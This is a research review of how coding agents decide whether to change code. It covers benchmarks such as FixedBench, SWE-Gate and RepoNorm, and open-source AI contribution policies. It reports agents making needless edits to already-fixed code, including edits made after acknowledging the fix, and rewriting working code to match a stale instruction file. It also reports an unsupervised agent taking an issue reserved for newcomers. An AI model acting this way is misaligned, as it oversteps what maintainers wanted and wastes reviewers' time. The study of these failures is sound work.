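Training may explain why agents write a patch when they should ask or hold back, because researchers often build training data from pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues gathered 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 projects and trained a model to reproduce the patches. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) describes a training set of about two million pull requests. Every pull request is a change, so this data contains no example in which the right answer is to do nothing. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training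 strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends on passing tests that fail on the original code, a model never earns it by leaving the code alone.

However, AI companies don't publish everything they train on, and some of their training may push the other way. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company trains its model Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training two copies of a model, giving one of them extra tasks that require no change, and comparing how often each makes needless edits. Without such an experiment, they can only infer the cause from how finished agents behave.

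### Bugs that no longer exist

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, May 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark that directly tests whether agents hold back. The researchers took 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix to each before giving the agent the original bug report. The agent should have left the code unchanged, although the researchers also allowed edits to tests, comments and documentation.

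The agents could run the code, and the fix was the latest entry in the project's history. Even so, they made needless changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the model. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B.

The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. One version gave the agent only the bug report. Another began "Please edit the codebase to address the following task". A third told the agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it. The last version added: "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes."

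| Instructions | Held back, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Held back, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce, then fix | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce, then fix or report that the bug is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both improved only when the instructions also said that they could stop, and this permission did not make either model noticeably worse at fixing bugs that were still there. Permission to stop also helped when the researchers removed the project's history and left the agent to install the software itself. In that setup, it raised the rate at which Sonnet held back from 50.0 percent with only the bug report to 72.9 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 52.5 to 85.0 percent.

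More reasoning seems to have made little difference. Gloaguen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at four levels of reasoning effort, and from lowest to highest it held back in 61.5, 63.3, 64.3 and 65.8 percent of cases. They report that the trend is not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence against a trend. Their rank test on four points gives a p-value of 0.083 even when the points are in perfect order, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

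The small size of the effect is more convincing. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini held back in 60.5 percent of cases, apparently at the same highest effort setting. Two runs of the same set-up therefore differed by more than the runs at the lowest and highest effort settings did.

### Noticing and stopping

An agent might edit working code because it hasn't noticed that the bug is gone, or it might notice and edit the code anyway. Only the second case fits the usual idea of action bias, a tendency to change code when it should be left alone.

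Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify what Sonnet did in each run to find out which happened. They checked this method against their own reading of 50 runs. About 80 percent of the behaviours GPT-5.4 reported matched ones they had found, and it missed a quarter of the behaviours they found.

When given only the bug report, Sonnet looked at the project's history in 63.8 percent of the runs where it held back and 31.4 percent of the runs where it made needless edits. It reproduced the bug, or tried to, before editing in 49.2 percent of the runs where it held back and 30.0 percent of the runs with needless edits. In 87.1 percent of the runs with needless edits, it fixed a similar problem that the report did not describe.

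According to the published percentages, Sonnet made needless edits in 70 of the 200 runs. In 18 of those, it had explicitly acknowledged that the bug was already fixed. It had not done so in the other 52, so Sonnet had apparently missed this in about three quarters of the runs with needless edits.

When Sonnet was told to reproduce the bug first, it acknowledged the fix in 159 runs but held back in only 131, so it must have edited the code in at least 28 runs after acknowledging the fix. With permission to stop, it acknowledged the fix in 162 runs and held back in 161.

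Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is what the agent counts as success, since it can usually tell that the bug is gone once it checks. The results from the last two sets of instructions support this conclusion. When the agent is given only a bug report, which is probably closer to how many people use these agents, failing to notice that the bug is gone accounts for more of the needless edits.

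Another of their experiments also suggests that the agents did not simply prefer to act. The researchers applied a weaker model's incorrect or incomplete patch in 150 tasks, so the agent still needed to change the code. Given only the bug report, Sonnet left the code unchanged in 70.7 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3 percent. Both models held back more often here than when the fix was correct and no change was needed.

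These tasks were harder than the others, because the weaker model had failed at all of them. Still, an agent with a strong action bias should hold back less often on broken code. More likely, the agents took the earlier patch as a sign that somebody had dealt with the issue, and didn't check well enough whether it worked.

The instructions that worked best in the main experiment made agents more likely to leave code unchanged when it still needed a fix. With permission to stop, Sonnet made this mistake in 81.3 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 93.6 percent. An operator who used these instructions would get fewer needless edits but more unfinished repairs.

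Nobody appears to have published FixedBench results for newer models. The closest evidence is *SWE-Residual* (October 2026), in which agents, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, continued another agent's incomplete work. It measured how often agents changed files that the correct solution changes but the earlier agent had left alone. They did so in 40.5 to 47.9 percent of runs when they started from scratch, but in only 6.7 to 15.0 percent when they continued the earlier work. They often opened the files and left them unchanged. *SWE-Residual* calls this "acceptance bias", because the agents accepted the earlier work as a guide to what remained to be done. Newer models therefore still have trouble with partial fixes, but the study doesn't show whether they still edit code that is already correct.

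### A technical fact, but no social one

FixedBench covers only one reason for leaving code alone, a technical fact that the agent can recognise by running the code. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) divides invalid bug reports into seven kinds, including questions, feature requests, complaints about software that is working as designed, and bugs that a newer version has already fixed. A reserved issue doesn't belong to any of the seven, because it is a valid report of a real bug.

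For the same reason, the best instructions in FixedBench would not help with reserved issues. They tell the agent to stop if it can't find the bug, and "otherwise fix the issue". In all four header-row projects, the bug is easy to reproduce. An agent that followed the instructions perfectly would write a patch for all four, including the one that is saving the bug for its October workshop.

In FixedBench, many agents missed a fix at the top of the project's history, which is some reason to expect them to miss social facts too. But an agent may find a comment like "please leave this for the workshop" easier to interpret than a test result, because the comment is in the issue itself and contains an explicit instruction.

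### Good tests, poor patches

Another widely discussed result seems at first to show that agents write unwanted patches. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. For the study, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the Python projects in SWE-bench, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

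The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore adjusted the agents' results for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. Even then, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

METR's study doesn't measure how often agents write patches nobody wants, because every task came from SWE-bench Verified and had a merged fix. METR asked reviewers for the main reason they rejected each patch and gave them three options: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. A maintainer who thought the issue should have been left for a beginner had no category for that. METR also paid reviewers by the hour, so even a patch too trivial for a volunteer to spend an evening on would have been worth reviewing.

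The result shows that passing tests is weak evidence that a patch is ready to merge. METR doesn't take it as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date.

The needless edits in FixedBench might also reflect a general habit of changing too much, which researchers call over-editing. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured over-editing in 7,660 successful runs by 18 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

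On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61 percent of the extra edits were to test files and another 13 percent were to documentation. Outside the test files, agents changed only about 1.09 times as many lines as developers.

On average, 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14 percent in developers' patches. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, the figures were about 20 percent for agents and 21 percent for developers. A stricter check on SWE-bench Verified put developers 4.5 percentage points ahead, but it probably favours them because it uses the developer's own patch as a reference. Overall, agents and developers seem roughly equal at limiting code changes to what the task needs.

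Goel and colleagues found that 89 percent of the unneeded code blocks they checked on SWE-bench Verified changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error on some inputs, so a reviewer can't skip them. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

Every patch in this study solved a task that needed a change, so the study measures how much an agent changes when a change is appropriate, but not whether the agent can tell when one is. An agent could fix the header-row bug with a single well-placed condition and still be doing an exercise meant for the student.

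### Asking how, but not whether

When the written record is unclear, an agent can ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do, by removing details from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Another model played a user who had the full description and could answer questions. Even when an issue was very vague, the agents almost never asked unless their instructions encouraged it. When required to ask, the agents solved up to 74 percent more issues than without asking.

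The researchers also gave agents a random mix of complete and vague issues to see whether they could tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44 percent of the vague issues and asked needlessly about 8 percent of the complete ones when the instructions said only that it could ask if something was unclear. When the instructions called questions critical to success, those figures fell to 18 and 3 percent. Encouraging Llama 3.1 70B to ask questions made it ask about nearly every issue, including more than 90 percent of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good at SWE-bench tasks as Sonnet 4, never asked under any of the instructions.

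These models are old now, but later work finds similar problems. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks, half of them in software engineering, and removed, contradicted or made ambiguous three to five necessary pieces of information in each. Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. On the software tasks, four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 67 to 85 percent with full information. When they had to ask for it, they solved 1 to 9 percent.

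That collapse makes the agents look worse at resolving gaps than they were, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The models resolved between 24 and 36 percent of the gaps in the software tasks. An agent with an independent one-in-three chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only about one in 81 tasks.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for relevant questions. It became better at both asking questions and solving tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database tasks. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary training discourages questions, but doesn't show that it does.

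Research with GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 suggests that the problem persists. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

In all of these studies, the agent needs the missing information to write a correct patch. With a reserved issue, the agent already knows enough to fix the bug, so it doesn't have this reason to ask. If an agent in HiL-Bench asked whether the maintainers were saving the issue for a newcomer, the simulated colleague would reply "irrelevant question", and the agent's score for asking would fall.

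Data from real use are more encouraging. Anthropic examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and another 11 percent of stops were to get approval before acting. Claude itself classified these reasons. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

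Even if other agents also ask mainly about complex tasks, this may not protect newcomers' issues. Maintainers choose those issues because they are simple, so the agents would ask about them least. The Anthropic sessions also had a user present who could reply. MJ Rathbun, the agent in the Matplotlib case, worked mostly alone, and its operator had told it not to come back with questions.

### Is the operator's instruction to blame?

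That suggests a simpler explanation for the Matplotlib case. The operator told the agent to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests, and it did. On this view, agents write unwanted patches because people ask for patches, and the explanation doesn't require a bias from training.

There is good evidence that instructions affect whether agents change code. In FixedBench, changing a few lines of instructions raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate of holding back from 36.5 to 88.5 percent on the same tasks. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a project's instruction file for agents, AGENTS.md, was out of date and contradicted the existing code. OpenAI's agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. When the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, Codex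 CLI stopped rewriting existing code altogether.

But instructions can't be the whole explanation. When the agents in FixedBench were given only the bug report, with no explicit instruction to edit anything, they still made needless changes in at least 35 percent of cases. A bug report usually implies a request for a fix, but a programmer who received one for a bug that no longer existed would normally say so and stop.

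Agents also respond differently to the same words. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in the AGENTS.md tests, with or without the extra sentence. The two agents could differ because of their models or the software around them. But in the tests of vague issues, Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder ran in the same software and only Sonnet asked questions, so that difference must come from the models, and presumably from how their developers trained them.

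Training and instructions may also work together, since training probably affects how literally a model takes the word "fix". An operator can't change the training but can easily change the instructions. One more line could have told MJ Rathbun to find out whether a project wanted a fix, and to treat "no" as a successful result. FixedBench suggests that the second instruction matters, though its results concern bugs that no longer existed.

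Every issue that SWE-bench tells an agent to fix is one for which the maintainers accepted a fix. The tasks therefore also give the agent no reason to treat a maintainer's instruction differently from one by an outsider, such as MJ Rathbun's operator.

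## Can agents infer a project's norms from its repository?

An operator who wants an agent to respect a project's norms could have it study the repository before it starts on any issue. A repository often holds a contribution guide, tests, settings and years of past changes. Researchers have built tools that study these, and they help with norms about how to write and submit a change. They help much less with norms about whether to make a change, because projects mostly record those in places the tools don't search, if they record them at all.

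Even written norms are easy to miss. Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates, requires contributors to add tests, update the documentation and write an entry in CHANGES.rst. In one experiment, the model Qwen 3.5 Flash had to extend Jinja's groupby filter, which sorts items into groups, with an option for handling upper and lower case. The model wrote the code, the tests and a note in the documentation, and its patch passed all 171 functional checks. But the model left out the CHANGES.rst entry, which the task description had not mentioned.

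*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a tool that works out a project's norms in advance and gives them to a coding agent as a set of files.

### How RepoNorm finds a norm

RepoNorm records each norm as a rule, the files it covers (its scope), the condition under which it applies, and any exception. From the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", it would record "use pytest" as the rule, the project's tests folder as the scope, "when adding new tests" as the condition, and no exception. Without the condition, an agent might rewrite hundreds of existing tests to use pytest.

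To find written norms, RepoNorm collects the project's documentation, settings and automated workflows, and a language model extracts candidate norms from them. The tool checks that each supporting passage exists. A separate model call then checks whether the passage supports the norm's rule, scope and condition. For example, a command that runs in one workflow isn't necessarily a rule for the whole project.

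RepoNorm also infers unwritten norms from patterns in the code. For example, Jinja's "first" and "random" filters each pick an item from a list. Their code differs, but if the list is empty, both return a special "undefined" value that the library's users can configure. From these two cases, a model might infer that every filter that turns a list into a single value does the same when the list is empty.

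The tool then looks for counterexamples. It lists the functions in the same file, and a model judges whether each one supports the guess, contradicts it, is irrelevant or is unclear. The filters "last", "min" and "max" support the guess. But "sum" normally returns zero for an empty list, and "join", which strings items together, returns an empty piece of text. RepoNorm therefore narrows the guess to filters that select one of the items they receive, which excludes "sum" and "join". It also doesn't treat "min" and "max" as independent evidence, because they share the same underlying code.

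Without the counterexamples, RepoNorm could have given an agent a broader norm, under which a new filter for multiplying numbers should return "undefined" for an empty list. The narrower norm does not specify what the filter should return in that case.

In the final stage, RepoNorm accepts each candidate, rejects it or marks it for review. If a question remains, it can search the project's Git history. For the Jinja norm, the history confirms that the treatment of empty lists survived when the developers reorganised some filters to add asynchronous versions, which let a program do other work while it waits. RepoNorm uses history only as supplementary evidence, so an old change cannot establish or refute a norm without support from the current files.

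The accepted norms go into a folder organised by the parts of the project they cover. When an agent starts a task, it chooses which norms to read.

### Better compliance, from a low starting point

He, Zhang and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. They built a benchmark, RepoNormBench, with 160 norms relevant to these tasks and automated checks for them. Three models attempted every task with and without RepoNorm's guidance.

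The largest improvement was in contribution norms, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, notes in the code, style and type annotations. The researchers calculated the share of applicable norms that each patch met, then averaged these shares across tasks.

| Model | Contribution norms met without RepoNorm | With RepoNorm | Relative gain | Passed functional tests without RepoNorm | With RepoNorm |
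|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.82% | 49.19% | 45.44% | 59.50% | 68.60% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.15% | 43.39% | 34.94% | 44.63% | 52.07% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.28% | 33.28% | 31.64% | 30.58% | 36.36% |

The relative gains of 31.64 to 45.44 percent correspond to 8 to 15 percentage points. Even with RepoNorm, all three models missed more than half of the contribution norms on an average task.

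Giving the agents general project documentation generated by a tool called CodeWiki changed these figures by less than three points in either direction. Explaining how the code works therefore seems to help compliance less than stating what a contributor has to do.

The functional gains of 5.79 to 9.09 points were not statistically significant. Few patches both passed the functional tests and met every applicable norm. In 121 tasks, the three models produced ten, six and two such patches with RepoNorm, compared with four, three and one without it.

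RepoNorm's accepted norms were fairly accurate but incomplete. GPT-6 Astra judged 86 percent of a sample of 300 to be correct in every detail, but the accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the benchmark's 160 norms (21.88 percent) and partly covered another 28. Compliance could still improve because many norms apply to several tasks. For example, a model that learns about Jinja's changelog can use that knowledge in every task where it applies. When an automated reviewer accepted more of the uncertain candidates, full coverage rose to 52.5 percent and precision fell to about 75 percent.

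It is unclear how much inferring unwritten norms contributed to RepoNorm's benefit, because the study did not test written and inferred norms separately. Much of the benefit may have come from finding rules already in writing, since a contribution guide often states rules such as Jinja's changelog requirement. RepoNorm made little difference to norms about how the software behaves, 88 to 96 percent of which agents already met.

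### Why agents don't look for what is missing

An agent could search a repository for unwritten rules, but it would first have to suspect it was missing something. Jiang and colleagues, whose PRAXIS method turns an agent's mistakes in practice tasks into notes, examined why this often doesn't happen.

Giving an agent the source code of everything that the correct solution to each task relied on raised its success rate only from 19.1 percent to about 23 percent, and summaries of the same code added very little. In many cases, the agent had the right parts but did not know how the project expected it to combine them.

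In one task, the agent had to set up a system that finds relevant documents and passes them to a language model. Its code ran without errors but failed every test because it had overlooked two unwritten requirements. The project adds a standard template to each search query, and the stored documents need the same template to match the queries. Other parts of the program also get the language model from a shared register. The agent hadn't put it there, so they silently used a default model.

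Both requirements came from how the agent's function had to fit with code elsewhere, so neither was visible in the function itself. The agent never looked for the missing information because nothing it had read or run gave it a reason to.

PRAXIS therefore shows the agent relevant notes whenever it opens the code they concern, without waiting for it to search. When the researchers replaced this with an ordinary search for related notes, the success rate fell from 32.1 to 28.2 percent. Judging from the percentages, there were 131 tasks, so the difference is only five tasks, which is weak evidence that the method of delivery matters.

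A reserved issue gives an agent even less reason to suspect a gap, since a correct patch for one passes every test.

### When the agent knows the rule

An agent may be told about a requirement and still write a patch that doesn't meet it. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from objections that reviewers raised to real pull requests. In one pull request, a contributor to Pydantic, a library for checking data, added a useful feature in a way that changed a public interface. A reviewer pointed out that this would break other people's code and suggested a compatible design, which the contributor adopted.

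The researchers adapted such objections into 303 tasks across 75 Python projects. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement. Four models received both the bug report and the requirement, and produced 644 patches that fixed the bug. Of these, 221 (34 percent) violated the requirement. The best model, GPT-5.5, violated it in 67 of its 227 working patches.

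When the researchers left out the requirement, about half of the working patches broke it. Stating it therefore helped considerably, though the models also fixed somewhat fewer bugs, perhaps because they had more to handle. These rates don't apply to ordinary bug fixes, because the researchers kept a requirement only if a natural fix could pass the functional tests and still break it.

Projects often state their requirements in an instruction file for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. The files raised the agents' success rate by 2.4 percent on average, which was not statistically significant, and increased costs by up to 19 percent.

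Files that the agents generated themselves slightly lowered success on these tasks and on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, again not significantly, and raised costs by 20 percent or more. Most of the files included an overview of the project, but this did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

The agents did follow specific instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Using a named tool is probably easier than preserving compatibility with other people's code, so this doesn't contradict the SWE-Gate results.

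The AGENTS.md study is also weaker evidence against writing norms down than it may seem. It counted a task as successful if the tests passed, so an agent got no credit for adding a changelog entry that the file required. RepoNorm's evaluation did count such requirements, and it found that written guidance clearly improved compliance but had an uncertain effect on functional success. Both studies are consistent with instructions helping mainly with requirements that functional tests miss. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves recommend limiting the files to specific instructions that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

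### How to make a change, not whether to

All of these studies assume somebody wants the change. Every task in RepoNormBench is a feature request. SWE-Gate took its requirements from merged pull requests and discarded reviewers' requests about workflow, as well as those only about documentation or style. He, Zhang and colleagues define norms as guidance on how contributors should implement, test and document changes, which excludes a norm such as "leave this bug for the October workshop".

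The four imaginary projects with the header-row bug have the same code, so RepoNorm would infer the same norms for each. In the project with the workshop, it might prompt the agent to add a test and a changelog entry. The agent would then submit a more complete patch, even though nobody wanted it to submit one.

The local Git history that RepoNorm searches would not help much either, because it contains only changes the project accepted at some point. Suppose the maintainers had rejected three earlier patches to export_csv() because companies' import scripts relied on the doubled header. Those patches would not appear in that history.

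Reverted changes are a useful exception. The imaginary library's slow total() function corrects for rounding, and its history includes a faster version that the maintainers reverted after it broke people's scripts. If RepoNorm proposed the correction as a norm and searched the history to check it, the revert would be strong supporting evidence. An agent that read the resulting norm would probably avoid the obvious patch, but it still wouldn't learn what the maintainers had decided on their call.

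RepoNorm could also extract a written rule about who may take an issue, such as the one Matplotlib later added to its contributing guide. But it organizes norms by the part of the code they cover, and this rule covers issues, not code. An agent that looked up only the norms for the file it was editing might miss the rule.

The instructions that projects write for agents are also mostly about how to work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active repositories in October 2026 and found instruction files in 26.3 percent of them. The rules in these files most often covered code conventions, building the software and the agent's workflow. Among files with rules about pull-request descriptions, 23.3 percent required a link to related issues or pull requests. An agent that took the workshop's bug could follow that rule by linking to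 the bug's issue, even though it should have left the issue alone.

About 74 percent of the instructions in these files came without a reason. An agent can follow "add a changelog entry" without knowing why. The reason matters more for an instruction like "don't change the CSV header", because an agent that knows import scripts depend on the header can tell that a major release might be the time to change it.

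Some projects also keep their instructions private. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes instruction files as a form of written-down tacit knowledge, and estimates that about a fifth of projects with files for agents keep all of them out of the shared repository. A team member's agent might have the file locally, while a volunteer's agent would not.

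Code review records are another possible source. Farrag found that when reviewers point to code outside a pull request, they mostly name a function or other defined item, and suggests that projects could list the items their reviewers mention most. Such a list would help agents reuse existing code, but to find out whether anybody wants a change, an agent would need to look at how maintainers treat issues.

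### Testing a guess against the tracker

RepoNorm's method of making a guess, looking for counterexamples and narrowing the guess could also work on a project's issue tracker. As an early precedent, *Externalization of software behavior by the mining of norms* (Avery, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that extracts norms from bug reports, so that people who missed the original discussions could still learn what a community expected. Those norms concerned how the software should behave, but reports and comments may also contain evidence about who should fix what.

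Suppose an agent wants to test the guess that issues labeled "good first issue" go to first-time contributors in the imaginary table library. The project has closed 40 issues with that label. The rule would be to leave the issue for a newcomer, and the scope would be every issue with the label. The agent does not yet know the conditions or exceptions.

The agent first checks who solved the 40 issues and finds that newcomers solved 11 and regular contributors solved 29. If the guess is meant to describe what usually happens, it is wrong. Checking outcomes alone could seem to refute the guess on real trackers too, since Hoshikawa and colleagues found newcomers' pull requests for only about a quarter of labelled issues.

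But the maintainers may still have kept those issues for newcomers. In Jinja, "sum" is a genuine counterexample because the guess was about what the code does, and "sum" does something else. A regular contributor who takes a labelled issue, however, may be breaking a norm that still exists. Even if newcomers had solved all 40 issues, that wouldn't prove the norm existed, because the issues might have been easy and nobody else interested in them.

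The maintainers' reactions are better evidence. Suppose they accepted 20 of the regular contributors' fixes without comment. In another six cases, a maintainer first wrote something like "no takers, so go ahead". In the last three, a maintainer first asked the contributor to wait and give a newcomer a chance.

Those nine comments are more informative than the 40 outcomes. If the six released issues had all been open for more than three months, and the three requests to wait all came within the first month, the agent could guess that the maintainers keep labelled issues for newcomers at first and release them if nobody takes them. It should then leave a week-old issue alone but could reasonably ask about a year-old one.

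With real data, each step would be harder. In Hoshikawa and colleagues' sample, projects that used the label gave it to only about 27 issues a year on average, and only some of those would have a revealing comment. An agent that narrowed its guess by age or type of issue might be relying on two or three cases, and it could easily find a pattern where there was none.

Combining data from several projects would provide more cases, but maintainers' behavior differs between projects. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), outcomes vary more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for people's. Repositories also differ greatly in whether an agent's pull request receives any review or comment. If a project's maintainers rarely comment on anything, their silence when a regular contributor takes a labelled issue is very weak evidence that they don't mind. A project's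 practices can also change, as when Godot stopped using the label for a time.

The agent would also need to know what the issue looked like when somebody started work on it. Hoshikawa and colleagues found that 90 percent of labelled issues received the label within 67 days of being opened, so some went without it for more than two months. A regular contributor who started work before a maintainer added the label did not ignore it.

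Agents that use ordinary accounts would also distort the count of newcomers. If Matplotlib's maintainers had merged MJ Rathbun's patch, the merge would have looked like support for the norm the agent had broken. Filtering out agents would be unreliable, since Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40 percent of projects with signs of agent use had none in their commits (the individual recorded changes).

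The method would fail for a decision without precedent. If the October workshop is the project's first, the agent can't infer from past issues that the maintainers have picked the header-row bug as an exercise. It would have to find a comment about it or hear it from a maintainer. The same is true of many deferred trade-offs, because each depends on the drawbacks of one particular fix.

RepoNorm would also not accept most norms inferred from a tracker, because it requires support from the project's current files. The guess about newcomers is supported only by past events, so it would stay marked for review, which seems right for a guess based on nine comments. Maintainers can accept or reject such candidates on a web page, although He, Zhang and colleagues used an automated reviewer in their evaluation. A maintainer of the table library could confirm or correct the three-month rule in a few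 seconds, and her answer would cover every issue with the label.

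## Does writing the norms down solve the problem?

Once a maintainer has confirmed a norm in writing, agents that read it don't have to infer it from old discussions. The maintainers of LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, did this in December 2025, when they banned the use of AI to fix good first issues. But few projects have such a rule, and researchers know little about how often agents or their operators obey. Some maintainers now limit or refuse outsiders' pull requests instead, which works even if the agent understands nothing about the project but also affects beginners.

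### One norm at LLVM

For years, LLVM had no formal policy against nuisance contributions. These had always been a problem, but AI-assisted ones increased over 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the change that introduced the project's general AI policy. After three forum discussions and several meetings, the maintainers decided that every contribution needs a human author who vouches that it is worth the time it takes to review.

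That requirement alone would not protect a beginner's issue, because an experienced contributor could have an agent write the patch, then personally check it and vouch for it. The maintainers covered this case in a separate change, LLVM's *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues*. They wrote that "[u]sing AI to fix them makes no sense" because these issues are supposed to help newcomers get to know the code and find easy work.

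People and agents can still start on an issue without opening the policy. LLVM posts a list of steps on each good first issue, such as checking that nobody else is working on it. In *Add note about AI tools in good-first-issue text*, Baranov (2025) proposed expanding the step about writing the fix to mention that LLVM's policy forbids using AI tools for it. An agent is much more likely to see the rule there. GitHub's Copilot, for example, receives an issue's existing comments along with the issue.

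By January 2026, the ban was part of LLVM's AI Tool Use Policy, which also bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. An unsupervised agent like MJ Rathbun, which took the newcomers' issue at Matplotlib, would break both rules.

However, the ban restricts only the use of AI tools, so a compiler engineer with twenty years' experience could fix a good first issue by hand and comply, although a beginner would lose the exercise. The ban could also restrict the beginners it is meant to protect, because the policy objects to "fully automating" the fix but forbids any use of AI tools on these issues. That might include a student who writes the patch and asks an AI why it doesn't compile.

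In the imaginary project saving the header-row bug for its October workshop, LLVM's rule would work as long as somebody had added the label. It would not help with the version of the bug that companies' import scripts relied on, because that bug was left open as a deferred trade-off, not as an exercise. For low-priority fixes, the policy has a "golden rule" that the benefit of a contribution should outweigh the reviewing time it takes. But the policy also describes the factors involved as "impossible to weigh objectively" and leaves the decision to the maintainers. An agent could read all of this and still not know whether fixing the header row was worth half an hour of someone's time.

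### What other projects' policies cover

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 245, or about one in eight. They added 36 policies from other well-known projects and organisations. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, combined an earlier version of that dataset with a list that volunteers maintain. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the rules of 67 prominent projects as they stood in February 2026.

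| Survey | Sample | Reject AI contributions | Rules about which issues to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and colleagues | 281 policies | 42 (15%), for code | Not counted |
| Robles and German | 209 projects | 42 (20%) | 6 reserve good first issues; 6 require an accepted issue |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 projects | 14 (21%) | Not counted separately |

Most policies allow AI under certain conditions. In the largest survey, 83 percent permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code, 67 percent required a person to be closely involved, for example by reviewing and testing the work, and 49 percent required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Yang and colleagues found that 40 of the 67 projects they studied mainly set special conditions for AI, while 13 mainly applied their usual quality standards regardless of the tool.

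Rules about which issues to take are much rarer. Robles and German counted two groups of projects with such rules, which together include at most 12 of the 209 projects they studied (6 percent). They may have missed some, because their classification scheme had no category for these rules. They used a language model to look for anything else worth mentioning, then checked the results by hand. None of the surveys counted policies that cover only disclosure or quality, but most of the rules they describe concern whether and how contributors use AI.

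An accepted-issue rule helps only if "accepted" means the maintainers want a patch now. In all four versions of the header-row example, a maintainer had confirmed the bug, so an agent could reasonably have considered the issue accepted.

More projects may be starting to reserve issues for newcomers. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half. Two of the revisions banned AI for issues labelled as easy and as having instructions.

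The new policies also make it harder for an agent to ask questions. Of the 281 policies, 78 (28 percent) forbid AI-written communication, though many of these allow AI-written code. An agent that posted a question under an issue before writing a patch would break such a rule, so a person would have to post the question instead.

### Do agents and their operators obey?

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents leave an issue alone because of a rule. The best evidence that policies change behaviour is about disclosure. Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich studied 385 policies and, according to Hora and colleagues' summary, found that adopting a policy increased AI disclosure and led to richer discussions during review.

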